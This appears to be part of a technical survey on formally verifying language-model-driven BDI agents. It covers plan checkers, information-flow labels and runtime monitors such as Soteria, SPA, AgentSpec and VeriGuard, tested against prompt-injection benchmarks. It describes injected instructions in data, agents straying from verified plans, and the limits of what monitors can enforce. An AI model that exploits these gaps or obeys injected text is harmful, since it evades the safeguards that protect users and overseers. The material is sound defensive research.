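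Calling the robot with Q1 unsafe would require evidence of harmful behaviour, such as an unacceptable accident rate in tests or a prompt that makes it move towards a person. The five premises explain why a model checker cannot rule out such evidence in advance, but not how likely anyone is to find it.

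## What can still be proved if the language model may answer anything

Developers can't predict every reply from the robot's language model, but they can limit what a reply can change. Suppose the robot accepts only "yes" or "no" and treats anything else as no answer. A model checker can then explore all three outcomes at each question, just as AJPF explores every combination of percepts. If φ1 holds on every branch, it holds whatever the language model replies.

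### The replacement result

Let O be the finite set of answers that the agent can receive, including a special answer "none" for replies that are missing or unusable. Let M_O be the transition system in which the agent gets a free choice from O instead of querying the language model, so each query has one successor for every element of O. Let M_L be the transition system of the same agent with a real language model L. A linear-time property is one that each individual run either has or lacks, as with φ1, φ2 and φ3. For any such property φ:

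**If M_O ⊨ φ, then M_L ⊨ φ for every language model L whose answers always lie in O.**

To prove this, we show that every run of M_L is also a run of M_O, so Runs(M_L) ⊆ Runs(M_O). The two systems have the same initial states, so any run of M_L starts in an initial state of M_O. At each step where the agent does not query the language model, both systems have the same transitions. When the agent does query it, it receives some answer o in O, and M_O has a transition for o that leads to the same state. Every run of M_L is therefore a run of M_O, and since φ holds on every run of M_O, it holds on every run of M_L.

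The proof assumes only that L's answers lie in O, so it still holds if L is random, if it remembers earlier conversations, or if its supplier replaces it. An attacker who controls the whole prompt can at most choose the answer, and the checker has already explored every answer. The number of possible prompts, which made the robot with Q1 impossible to check, no longer matters. The argument would also work for an infinite O, but an exhaustive search needs a finite number of branches.

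O must include "none" because a language model sometimes fails to answer. Suppose the robot uses the language model to word each call for help, and the server is down. If M_O always supplies an answer, the checker may prove φ2 even though the real robot waits forever beside the patient. The program therefore needs a time limit, after which it continues with "none", and the checker must explore that branch too.

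Slow answers cause a different problem, because somebody may step into the path while the program waits 20 seconds for a reply. A program that tests a rule's guard before the question and acts after the answer could then move while believing p. The checker finds this run only if M_O lets the percepts change between the question and the answer. Developers can fix the program by making it test the guard again just before the action.

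### Stray answers, endless delays and leaks

The result fails if an answer can fall outside O. In *astra-langchain4j*, Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea (2026) built agents in the BDI language ASTRA that asked a language model where to play in noughts and crosses. The program extracted a row and a column from each reply, but the square was sometimes already taken. If O contains only the free squares, such a reply lies outside it and the proof does not apply. Developers can add the taken squares to O or convert these replies to "none", but either way the program must specify what happens next.

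The language model must also influence the agent only through its answer. If it can call a lift or edit the belief base by itself, the real robot can take steps that are not in M_O.

Liveness properties are harder to prove than safety properties under free choice, because the checker can pick an unhelpful answer every time. Such runs also occurred in another of Collier and colleagues' agents, which used a second prompt to ask the language model whether the proposed move was good and requested a new move if it was not. The agent sometimes got stuck rejecting every available move, although at least one was good. The experiments used small language models from 2024. Current ones would probably play better, making the endless run less likely in the real agent, but the run would remain in M_O and the proof would still fail.

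Some properties compare several runs with one another, and these may hold under free choice but fail for a real language model. The main example is information-flow properties, which concern what an observer can learn about a secret. Suppose the robot's language model is given a patient's diagnosis and picks one of two greetings for the robot's screen. Under free choice, either greeting can appear with either of two diagnoses, which gives four possible runs. A visitor who reads the screen learns nothing about the diagnosis, because each greeting is compatible with both. But a real language model might always choose "Hello" for one diagnosis and "Good morning" for the other. Only two of the four runs are then possible, and the greeting reveals the diagnosis.

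A stricter property would require the greeting to be the same for both diagnoses. If this property holds for a set of runs, it also holds for every subset. However, it cannot be proved here, because a language model that may answer anything can give a different greeting for each diagnosis.

### Four positions in the delivery robot

How much developers can prove depends on where the language model's answer enters the program. The table shows what happens to the robot's three properties when the answer is a free choice:

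| Position of the language model | What it returns | φ1 | φ2 | φ3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying beliefs | which of p, f and u are present | holds | holds | holds |
| Choosing between checked rules | one of two rules for a clear path | holds | holds | fails |
| Filling in a parameter | a speed for "move" | holds | holds | depends on the range |
| Writing plans or acting directly | a plan, or one of three actions | fails | fails | fails |

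**Supplying beliefs.** If a language model interprets the camera images and staff messages and reports which percepts are present, its eight possible reports are the eight combinations that AJPF has already explored. The transition system therefore does not change, and the existing proofs apply. If a missing answer is treated as "none", however, the belief base is left empty, so R1 applies and the robot moves, because the robot's rules treat the absence of p as a clear path. A missing answer should therefore add p.

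As with the camera, the proofs do not show that the reports are correct. If a patient has fallen in the path and the language model reports only p, R2 stops the robot and nobody calls for help. φ2 still holds, because the robot never believed f. φ3 becomes less informative, because its premise now depends on how often the language model reports a clear path.

BDI agents usually pass percepts through a belief revision function. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), this function ensures that new percepts do not logically conflict with existing beliefs. That would catch a report that contradicts itself, but a false report that a corridor is clear can still be consistent.

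A better protection is to let the language model add p but never remove it. The robot then believes p if either the camera's software or the language model reports a person. If the camera's software never misses a person in the path, the robot never moves into anyone, whatever the language model answers. The language model can still stop the robot for no reason or fail to report f.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) discusses NatBDI, an agent that comes close to this position. Its beliefs are sentences in natural language, and developers write its plan library. An inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, decides whether the beliefs satisfy a plan's guard. The delivery robot's belief base might contain "a nurse is standing in front of me", and the guard of R1 might be "the path is clear". Under free choice, the inference model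 can accept this guard, in which case the robot moves and violates φ1.

Developers could instead ask the inference model whether the sentences imply p and whether they imply f, store the two answers as beliefs, and let the program evaluate the guards. φ1 would then hold, although the robot would still hit the nurse if the inference model returned "no" for p. More usefully, two rules with contradictory guards could no longer both apply.

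ChatBDI uses a language model to translate between natural language and the formal messages that BDI agents exchange. If the agent accepts only translated messages that add one of its known beliefs, the language model only supplies beliefs. If the agent also accepts messages that add goals, the language model influences which part of the plan library the agent uses, and the checker has to explore every goal that a message can create.

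**Choosing between checked rules.** The developers rejected the earlier R4, so a new rule can take its number:

```
R4   +!deliver : { ~B p, ~B f }  <-  wait;
```

R1 and R4 both apply when the path is clear, and the language model chooses between them. It might choose to wait because a nurse has written that a bed is about to come through the door. If it does not answer, the program uses R1. In the other 18 situations only one rule applies, so the program does not query the model.

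Waiting adds 48 transitions to the original 178 but no new states. φ1 still holds because R1 is the only rule that moves the robot, and φ2 holds because R3 still applies whenever f is present. φ3 fails because the robot never leaves cell 1 if the corridor stays empty and the language model chooses R4 in every cycle.

Limiting the waiting is safer than assuming that the language model eventually chooses R1, which nobody can prove. Suppose the program allows two waits per cell and then uses R1 without asking the language model. The robot leaves each cell by its third clear cycle, so it arrives after at most nine clear cycles and φ3 holds again. The language model can now delay the delivery by at most six clear cycles. Counting the waits increases the number of states to 73.

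All this requires the program to test the guards itself. If it showed the language model all four rules and ran whichever one the model chose, the model could choose R1 while a person was in the path.

**Filling in a parameter.** Suppose R1's action becomes `move(V)` and the language model supplies the speed V. The guards have not changed, so φ1 and φ2 hold for any speed. A speed limit of one metre per second holds only if the program restricts the values it accepts. If it accepts only 0.2, 0.5 or 1, the limit holds and the robot still crosses each cell, so φ3 holds as well. If it accepts any number up to 1, the language model can answer 0 in every cycle and φ3 fails. If it accepts any number, the speed limit fails too.

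In noughts and crosses, the row and column are also parameters. A check that both lie between 1 and 3 still accepts a taken square, so the permitted pairs have to change as squares are filled.

Free text is the hardest parameter to check. If the language model writes the message that goes with a call for help, φ2 still holds because the robot makes the call, but the message might read "false alarm, nobody needs to come". A fixed message that includes only the robot's location would avoid this.

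**Writing plans or acting directly.** With Q1, O contains "move", "stop" and "call help", and the language model can choose any of them in any situation. It can move when p is present, which violates φ1. It can also stop in every cycle, which violates φ2 if f is always present and φ3 if the path is clear. An unchecked plan gives no stronger guarantee, since even one that uses only these three actions may start with "move". The developers can still prove that the robot will only move, stop or call for help, but this does not protect anybody in the corridor. To prove more, they would have to check each plan before the robot runs it.

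### Choosing the least unethical plan

Before language models could supply plans, researchers had verified an agent that uses plans from an unreliable source. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved that ETHAN, a BDI agent that controls an unmanned aircraft, chooses the available plan it believes is most ethical. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains that ETHAN treats its ordinary plans as ethical by default, on the assumption that testing or verification has already covered them. In exceptional circumstances it turns to a separate planning system, which is much harder to verify.

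Dennis, Fisher and colleagues described a prototype agent in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). When the agent has no applicable plan left, it sends a planner its goal and a list of ethical concerns. The planner returns several plans and labels each with the concerns it might violate. The agent then compares the labels using its own ranking, in which a higher number means a more serious violation.

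In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead and a member of staff is standing to the right. The planner returns three plans:

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with their rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with a person (3) |
| Continue | collision with the manned aircraft (4) |

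The agent turns left because the worst concern for that option has rank 2, while the worst concerns for the other options have ranks 3 and 4. Many systems only classify each choice as ethical or unethical. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that a ranking also lets developers verify that the agent takes the least bad option when every option is unethical.

In the verification, the checker replaced the planner with a stand-in. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, lists three ways of doing this:

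- The plans had no content, and the checker explored every combination of violated concerns. The property was that the aircraft always selects the least unethical plan.
- The plans and their consequences were fixed, but their availability varied. The property was that the aircraft lands on a road only if no field is available.
- The plans and their consequences were fixed, but each plan could succeed or fail. The property was again that the aircraft selects the least unethical plan.

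The first method applies the replacement result directly. With four concerns, a plan can have 2⁴ = 16 sets of labels, so three plans can have 16³ = 4,096 combinations. If the agent chooses correctly in all these cases, it chooses correctly for any planner, including a language model, that returns three plans with labels from this list.

The 2013 prototype used the third method for a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on and matches the agent's turns. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each of four properties. One property was that if the selected plan risks a collision with an aircraft, so does every plan the agent has not yet tried. Dennis and colleagues called the work preliminary, partly because they had to add beliefs to the program just to express these properties, and such beliefs could affect how it runs.

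These proofs depend on the planner's labels being correct. If the planner omits the risk to a person from its label for "turn right", only rank 1 remains, so the agent turns right and hits the member of staff. The property still holds because this was the least unethical plan according to the labels. A language model that wrote both the plans and the labels could make the same mistake in both. Dennis and Fisher note that case studies of ethical reasoning systems often use very simple methods to gather this kind of evidence, or assume that it arrives in the right form.

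The proofs also depend on the ranking. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes the result as showing that the agent selects the most ethical plan according to a specified policy. The 2013 paper accidentally shows why that qualification matters. Its printed code for the brake failure ranks the four concerns in the opposite order from the text, so damage to the agent's own aircraft is the most serious. This is probably a slip, since the agent in the paper turns left. But an agent using the printed numbers would continue towards the manned aircraft, because the paper's definition would make that the "least unethical" plan.

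### Changing contexts in a smart home

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later system, JUNO, that adapts its ethical reasoning to its circumstances. JUNO runs a smart home and can turn on the lights, start the games console or evacuate the house. In each cycle, it determines which contexts apply, such as night or fire, and updates the values in its ethical model. An ethical reasoner then returns the permissible actions, and JUNO selects one.

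AJPF explored every combination and sequence of contexts. For both a utilitarian and a Kantian version of JUNO, it proved □(B fire ⇒ ◇D evacuate), which means that whenever JUNO believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the residents. If a language model supplied JUNO's beliefs about which contexts applied, the proof would cover any answer that used only the contexts in the program. But if the model failed to report a fire, the residents could be left in the house.

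A language model could also make the final selection among the checked options. Apart from doing nothing, JUNO would still perform only actions that the ethical reasoner had permitted. However, the Kantian reasoner only rules actions out and does not rank the rest. The tested version used the utilitarian reasoner to break such ties. If a language model broke them instead, it might keep turning on the lights during a fire, unless the Kantian reasoner forbade this, and the evacuation property would then fail.

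Ethical reasoning can fail even when no component is unpredictable. Dennis gives the example of a smart home that fails to evacuate its residents during a fire. The home permits an action only if the total value of its consequences is positive. Safety is worth 10, but people leave the house only if they can see the way out. In the dark, an evacuation order alone makes nobody safe, so its value is 0. Turning on the lights has a value of −1 at times when being able to see has no value of its own. Neither action has a positive total, so the home permits neither and the residents stay in the burning house. A model checker would find this failure if developers used it to check that fire leads to evacuation.

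### An information-flow theorem for every program

The greeting example showed that a free choice cannot settle questions about secrets. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses labels instead. It defines LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that call language models. Every value in LLMbda can carry a label such as "secret" or "untrusted", and any result that depends on a labelled value gets the same label.

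Conversations with the language model have labels too. Once a program puts a secret into a prompt, the conversation becomes secret, and so does every later answer in it. A program can copy the conversation, read an untrusted email in the copy, and then discard the copy. The answer from the copy is still untrusted, but the main conversation does not become untrusted. Before a sensitive action, the program can require that the action's inputs have no forbidden label, and the run stops if any of them do.

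This would stop the robot from revealing the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is in the prompt, the greeting is secret too, and the program can keep it off a public screen. If the diagnosis is not in the prompt and had no other influence on the conversation, the language model's answer cannot depend on it.

Labels have to follow information through the program's control flow as well as its data. In one example, a program tells the language model that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. It then asks for x. The secret never appears in a prompt, but the answer would reveal it. LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the second message, because a decision based on a secret is not allowed to change a public conversation.

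The central theorem covers every program in the language. Suppose two starting situations differ only in values that an observer may not see. If the program always finishes, the observer sees each result with exactly the same probability in both situations. If some runs do not finish, the probabilities can differ slightly. Let μ and ν be the two distributions of visible results, and let div be the probability that a run produces no result. The statistical distance between them, which measures how well anyone could tell them apart, satisfies

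Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

If 2 percent of runs produce no result in one situation and 4 percent in the other, the distance is at most 3 percent.

The proof also uses an over-approximation. Garby and colleagues define a second way to run programs, which skips any part of the computation as soon as its label shows that the observer may not see it, and returns an empty value instead. Under this method, the two starting situations lead to the same distribution, because the program never uses the values in which they differ. Skipping cannot make a visible result less likely, because it avoids steps that might not have finished. Both distributions for the original program therefore lie below this common distribution, and the bound follows.

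The theorem holds even if the set of possible answers is infinite. A reply can even contain a new program, which LLMbda runs immediately under the label of the conversation that produced it. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and the interpreter they verified is also the program that calls the language model. The theorem assumes that each answer depends only on the conversation, so it would not apply if the language model could look up the diagnosis in the hospital's records by itself.

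Practical agents sometimes need to act on untrusted data, for example when choosing a subject line after reading an email. LLMbda lets a program endorse a value, which means treating it as trusted from then on. This weakens the protection against attackers, but the theorem for secrets still holds. Limiting the answer to a small set reduces the risk. If a program endorses one of n fixed subject lines, an attacker can influence at most log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for eight subject lines.

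Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data that agents read. The agent first tests and revises its generated code on artificial data until the code works, because an error message from the real account could carry untrusted text into the next attempt. Across three language models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The theorem does not rule out such failures, since the generated code may endorse untrusted data.

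With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75 percent of the tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL, an earlier defence that also tracks information flow, completed 66.7 percent without its policy checks and 37.5 percent with them. These figures come from three runs of 16 tasks, with margins of error of around 20 percentage points or more. The comparison suggests that an agent with strict tracking can still be useful. Endorsement probably helps, because without it the completion rate fell from 75 to 62.5 percent with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent with MiMo-v2.5.

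For the delivery robot, labels could block the instruction to drive through people that is written on the parcel's note. The note is untrusted, so any answer that depends on it is also untrusted, and the program can refuse to move on that answer. But the language model can also reply "move" to a prompt that contains only trusted percepts, including p. The labels would permit that move, although it violates φ1.

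## Plans written during operation, and monitors that block actions

Labels alone would let the robot move while it believes p, so a program has to check the language model's proposals against φ1 itself. The program can check a whole plan before the robot adopts it, or each action just before the robot carries it out, though some agents include neither check.

In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues let an AgentSpeak agent request missing plans from a language model. The agent can do this when it has no plan for a goal, or when one of its plans contains the built-in action `generate_plan`. The prompt lists the agent's actions, plans, beliefs and goals. A program extracts new rules from the reply and adds them to the plan library.

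In the paper's example, an agent on a grid has the goal of reaching home but no plan for it. A good reply would contain three rules: if home is here, do nothing; if home is in a neighbouring cell, move there; otherwise, pick a random free direction, move, and try again. Picking a free direction is a new goal that the agent also has no plan for, so it sends another request.

Ciatto and colleagues require that no two new rules have the same trigger and guard, and that the rules use only actions the agent already has. These constraints keep the library usable but do not include a check against a specification, so this is unchecked runtime use. They also mention that reusing generated plans can bloat the library and cause conflicts with the original plans.

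### How a new rule can undo an old proof

Suppose the delivery robot requests a rule for urgent deliveries, receives this one and puts it at the top of its library:

```
N1   +!deliver : { B u, ~B p }  <-  move;
```

The guard excludes p, so φ1 still holds. But N1 also applies when somebody has fallen beside the path, where the robot perceives f but not p. If the percepts are {f, u} in every cycle, the robot moves three times and arrives without calling for help, which violates φ2. R3 would have called for help here, but the robot never reaches that rule. The earlier proof of φ2 covers only R1 to R3.

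Developers could have checked N1 against φ1 without looking at the other rules, because φ1 concerns each action by itself. But φ2 depends on which rule the robot selects when several apply, so developers need to recheck the whole library. This is easy for a robot with 25 states, but AJPF might need hours for a larger agent, which is too long when the agent needs its new rule immediately.

The alternative is a contract that every rule must satisfy on its own. For each combination of percepts that a rule's guard allows:

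- if p is present, the rule must not move;
- if f is present, it must call for help;
- if neither is present, it must move.

R1 to R3 meet this contract and cover all eight combinations, so at least one rule always applies, and whichever rule the robot selects, its action is acceptable. φ1 to φ3 therefore still hold after adding any rules that meet the contract, in any order. N1 fails the contract for the combination {f, u}, and adding `~B f` to its guard fixes this. Checking a new rule takes at most eight cases.

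However, the contract is stricter than the specification. A rule that stops once and calls for help in the next cycle could satisfy φ2, but the contract forbids it. The language model's only real choice is whether to stop or call for help when somebody is in the path and nobody has fallen. The contract also assumes one action per rule. If a rule's body is `move; move`, its guard covers only the first step, and somebody may enter the path before the second.

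### Plans as guarded transition systems

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use contracts for agents that handle flight bookings, shop orders and files. These agents act by calling tools, which are functions of other software, such as one that cancels a reservation. Each tool has a contract consisting of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. There are also policy rules about the order of calls and the origin of the data in them. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it:

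∀c ∈ Cancel. ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Here c and c′ are tool calls, and c′ ≺ c means that c′ came before c. A language model drafts these formulas, and people correct and complete them. This took a few hours for each group of tasks.

When a user makes a request, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a guarded transition system, a set of states connected by steps, where each step can have a condition and can call a tool. Soteria computes a formula Σ(s) for each state s that describes all the values the plan's variables could have there. It then uses Dafny to check three things:

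1. **Tool contracts.** If a step with guard g calls tool a, the tool's precondition P must hold: Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.
2. **Progress.** The plan must be able to reach every state, so Σ(s) must be satisfiable. In every state where the plan branches, at least one guard must hold: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.
3. **Policy.** A record of all calls, their order and the origin of each value must satisfy every policy rule wherever the plan can end.

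The delivery robot would fail the progress check without R2, because no rule would apply when p is present and f is absent. In He and colleagues' example, a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects the plan because no path includes the required check for flights already flown. The language model then receives a description of the fault and revises the plan, retrying up to eight times.

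Soteria rejects any plan that contains a loop, so every run of an accepted plan is finite. This makes some "eventually" requirements easy to check. If an agent must read a file back after writing it, Dafny only has to confirm that every successful run includes that read. The delivery robot could not use such a plan for its whole journey, because it may have to stop any number of times before the corridor clears.

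Soteria verifies sub-plans for common procedures, such as cancelling a reservation, in advance. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool. The check of the larger plan proves the sub-plan's precondition and assumes its postcondition, without examining the steps inside. It therefore covers a policy rule that connects steps in two different sub-plans only if their preconditions and postconditions contain enough information about those steps.

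Sub-plans made verification much more likely to succeed. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria fully verified plans in 65 of 68 turns with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them. Sub-plans also reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8 and raised the share of plans that passed on the first attempt from 23.3 to 48.5 percent. If the retries run out, Soteria continues with the best partially verified plan it has.

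### When the agent may ignore its plan

In its usual mode, Soteria gives the plan to a language model as a list of remaining steps. The model chooses which tool to call next and can depart from the plan, so a monitor checks each proposed call. The monitor adds the call to the record of earlier calls, evaluates the tool's precondition and the relevant policy rules, and blocks the call if it would violate any of them. After a block, the model receives the reason and can look for another step in the plan.

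He et al. tested this on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks. They recorded no violations with any of the four language models they used. The table shows the share of tasks completed without a violation for two of the models. "Best alternative" is the highest result among an agent without protection and three other monitoring systems.

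| Tasks | GPT-5.4-mini, best alternative | GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, best alternative | Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 20.2% | 35.1% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 2.3% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The improvement for GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks is uncertain. In five repeated runs with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and the best alternative 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. The absence of violations is more reliable but less surprising, because the researchers counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. Zero violations shows that the monitor worked as designed, but the formulas may not cover the whole airline policy.

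To measure what each part contributes, the researchers added the parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plan with verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verification and sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
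| Verification, sub-plans and monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

With verification but no monitor, there were still 10 to 24 violations. Some may come from plans that never passed every check, but this can hardly explain all 12 violations in the third row for GPT-5.4-mini, since nearly all of its plans passed when it had sub-plans. More likely, the language model did not follow its plans.

The replacement result for free choice requires every run of the real agent to also be a run of the checked system. A plan that only guides the agent does not meet this condition, because the agent can take a path that isn't in the plan. Dafny proves that every path through the plan is acceptable, but this proof doesn't cover what the agent does outside the plan.

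The verified plan probably still helps the agent finish its tasks, because it gives the agent a next step after the monitor blocks a call. The experiment cannot show how much the plan helps, because no configuration used the monitor without a verified plan.

Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at that point. This mode requires a fully verified plan and does not use the monitor. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation. Strict mode blocks the lookup, although it is harmless and the monitor would allow it in the usual mode.

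### Plans that the agent must follow exactly

In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the plan is binding in all cases. A language model writes one complete plan for each request before any tool runs. A program checks the plan, and a conventional interpreter then executes it without adding, removing or reordering steps. Tool results can determine which of the plan's branches the interpreter takes but cannot create new ones. Every run therefore follows the checked plan, so the check also covers what the agent does.

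SPA checks information flow. Like LLMbda, it labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, but it follows the labels through the whole plan before the first tool call. It rejects a plan if secret data could reach a tool not authorized to receive it, or if untrusted data could influence an action that requires trusted input.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. An attacker has put their own account number on the invoice. A plan that pays that account follows the user's request exactly and contains no malicious instruction, but it sends the money to the attacker. SPA can prevent this because the account number keeps its "untrusted" label overnight and the payment tool can require trusted input.

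The language model that writes the plan never sees tool results or the contents of saved data, only descriptions of what earlier steps produced. A separate language model can extract information from untrusted text, but it cannot call tools, and its answers inherit the text's labels. If the checker rejects a plan or a tool fails, SPA ends the request instead of asking for a new plan. Girrens and Wang want to stop an attacker from using the feedback to influence the next plan, and to stop the language model from revising an unsafe plan until it passes. The second concern matters less if the checker is sound.

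Attacks succeeded 0.0 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2 percent on an extended version with several related requests in a row. But the information-flow checks also reduced the share of tasks completed, from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on the original benchmark and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on the extended one. This is mainly because many ordinary tasks depend on outside data, so the rule that blocks the attacker's invoice also blocks a legitimate one.

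Soteria and SPA prove different properties. SPA does not check whether the airline allows a cancellation, so it could accept a plan that cancels a partly used ticket if all the data came from trusted sources. Soteria can require that a refund amount come from an earlier reservation lookup, but it does not have SPA's general rule about untrusted data. An agent could use both checks, but it could not then complete any task that either one rejects.

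### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor needs no plan. For the robot with Q1, which accepts any action from the language model, a very short program could protect φ1. If the belief base contains p and the reply is "move", the program makes the robot stop instead. A model checker can then prove φ1 for every possible language model, because "move" is no longer an option in the 12 situations that contain p.

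φ2 and φ3 still fail, because the language model can answer "stop" in every cycle. No single reply violates φ2, since the robot could still call for help in the next cycle, so the monitor never has a reason to block anything.

The computer scientist Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that this limit applies to every monitor that can only observe a program and halt it. Such a monitor has seen only finitely many steps when it halts a run. To enforce a property exactly, it must let every good run continue, so it can halt a run only when no continuation would satisfy the property. Every violation must therefore become certain after finitely many steps. This is true of safety properties, but not of liveness properties, which a later step could still fulfil.

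A monitor that only blocks actions also cannot enforce some safety properties. If φ2 required a call for help within three cycles, a finite run could violate it, so it would be a safety property. But blocking "stop" in the third cycle would not produce the call, so the monitor would have to make it itself.

Developers can allow this by giving the monitor a fallback action. If the monitor replaces the language model's reply with "call help" whenever f is present, φ2 holds whichever language model is used. This fallback is R3 in another form, and the language model chooses actions only when nobody has fallen. As the monitor takes over more decisions, it becomes more like an ordinary plan library and needs the same verification.

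Soteria's monitor has a similar limit. It can block an agent from writing to a file it has not read, but it cannot make the agent reread the file afterwards. It checks for unmet obligations of this kind only when the task ends. The verified plan includes the necessary step, but only the strict mode requires the agent to take it.

### Rules, shields and verified policies

AgentSpec, by some of the researchers who later built ProbGuard, is a monitor that enforces rules written by developers. Each rule has a trigger, such as a proposed "move", and a predicate, such as p being in the belief base. Before each action, the monitor checks the relevant rules and blocks the action if it breaks one.

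He and colleagues translated their formulas into AgentSpec rules for comparison. On the airline tasks, agents committed 7 to 21 violations with these rules, depending on the language model, compared with 11 to 29 without protection. A monitor that evaluated all the safety formulas before every call would have blocked every predictable violation, so the translation probably lost some of the formulas' meaning. Rules about earlier calls or the origin of a value are the most likely to have been affected, because checking them takes more than a test of the current action.

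In *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, Ferrando and Cardoso propose safety shields for BDI agents. A shield is a monitor that the developer attaches to an individual plan by adding a temporal-logic formula. While the plan runs, the shield records its actions and belief changes and checks each command against the formula before the agent executes it. The agent tests a plan's guard only when the plan starts. If the agent must not move when p holds, and p becomes true after the first step of `move; move`, the guard misses the change but a shield can catch the second step.

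If a command would violate the formula, the shield blocks it. The agent then returns, if possible, to the point before the plan began and tries another plan for the same goal. The shield records which plans the agent has tried so that the agent does not keep repeating the same failure. The shield does not generate new plans, so if no other plan applies, the goal fails.

Shields would suit rules that a language model writes during operation. The robot could shield N1 with a formula that forbids moving while the robot believes f. On {f, u}, the shield would block the move, and the robot would exclude N1 and use R3 to call for help. N1 could still run when nobody has fallen. The robot would fall back on the developers' own rules, which AJPF could check in advance.

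Each shield covers only one intention and the plans under it. If the robot intends both to deliver medicine and to return to its charger, a shield on the delivery plan does not check moves made under the charging intention. The robot could still move into a person on its way to the charger. To enforce φ1 for the whole robot, developers would need a monitor that checks the actions of every intention.

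In all these examples, people decide what the monitor enforces. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the monitor before deployment. The model takes a security request in English and a description of the agent, and writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, and formal conditions the function must meet. Automated tests and the program verifier Nagini check the function, and the model revises it if they find a fault. During operation, the function checks the agent's actions.

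Nagini proves that if the function's inputs meet the stated preconditions, its result meets the postconditions. But a language model also supplies those inputs during operation by reading the agent's prompt, output and other available information. As with the delivery robot's percepts, the proof does not show that these inputs are correct. If the language model misreads a staff message and reports a clear path, the function allows the robot to move.

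On a benchmark with four kinds of attack, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero. Without it, about 50 to 64 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the language model. Asking a language model whether each action complied with the policy also reduced the rate to zero, but the agent then usually completed fewer tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, the rate reached zero before they added formal verification, so the proof was not responsible for the result. Because the benchmark has a limited number of attacks, it cannot show what the proof contributes in untested cases.

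The agent's response to a violation made a larger difference. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Block the whole action | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain it and also block the tool call | 0.0% | 63.3% |

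When the monitor explained its objection but didn't block the action, the agent could ignore the explanation, and some attacks still succeeded. Blocking without explaining stopped the attacks but often left the agent unable to finish. Using both gave the best result, which supports the idea behind Soteria that a blocked agent needs help finding another way to complete its task.

### The verifier tax

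In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) argue that blocking an agent's unsafe actions rarely leads it to complete the task both correctly and safely. They tested two fairly small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark that He and colleagues used. With each model, they ran three agents three times on every task, for a total of 2,970 runs.

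One agent called tools directly. Another made a plan, proposed an action and had the same language model check it. A third did the same but also gave the checking step the airline's or shop's policy. The agent could revise a rejected action. With GPT-OSS-20B on shop tasks, the checks blocked 94.1 percent of the proposed actions that broke the rules. Yet in 11 of the 12 combinations of language model, agent and task type, fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended both correctly and safely.

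The table compares the agent without checks with the one that has the policy. A run counts as safe only if it contains no violations.

| Language model and tasks | No checks: completed | No checks: completed safely | With policy: completed | With policy: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
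| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
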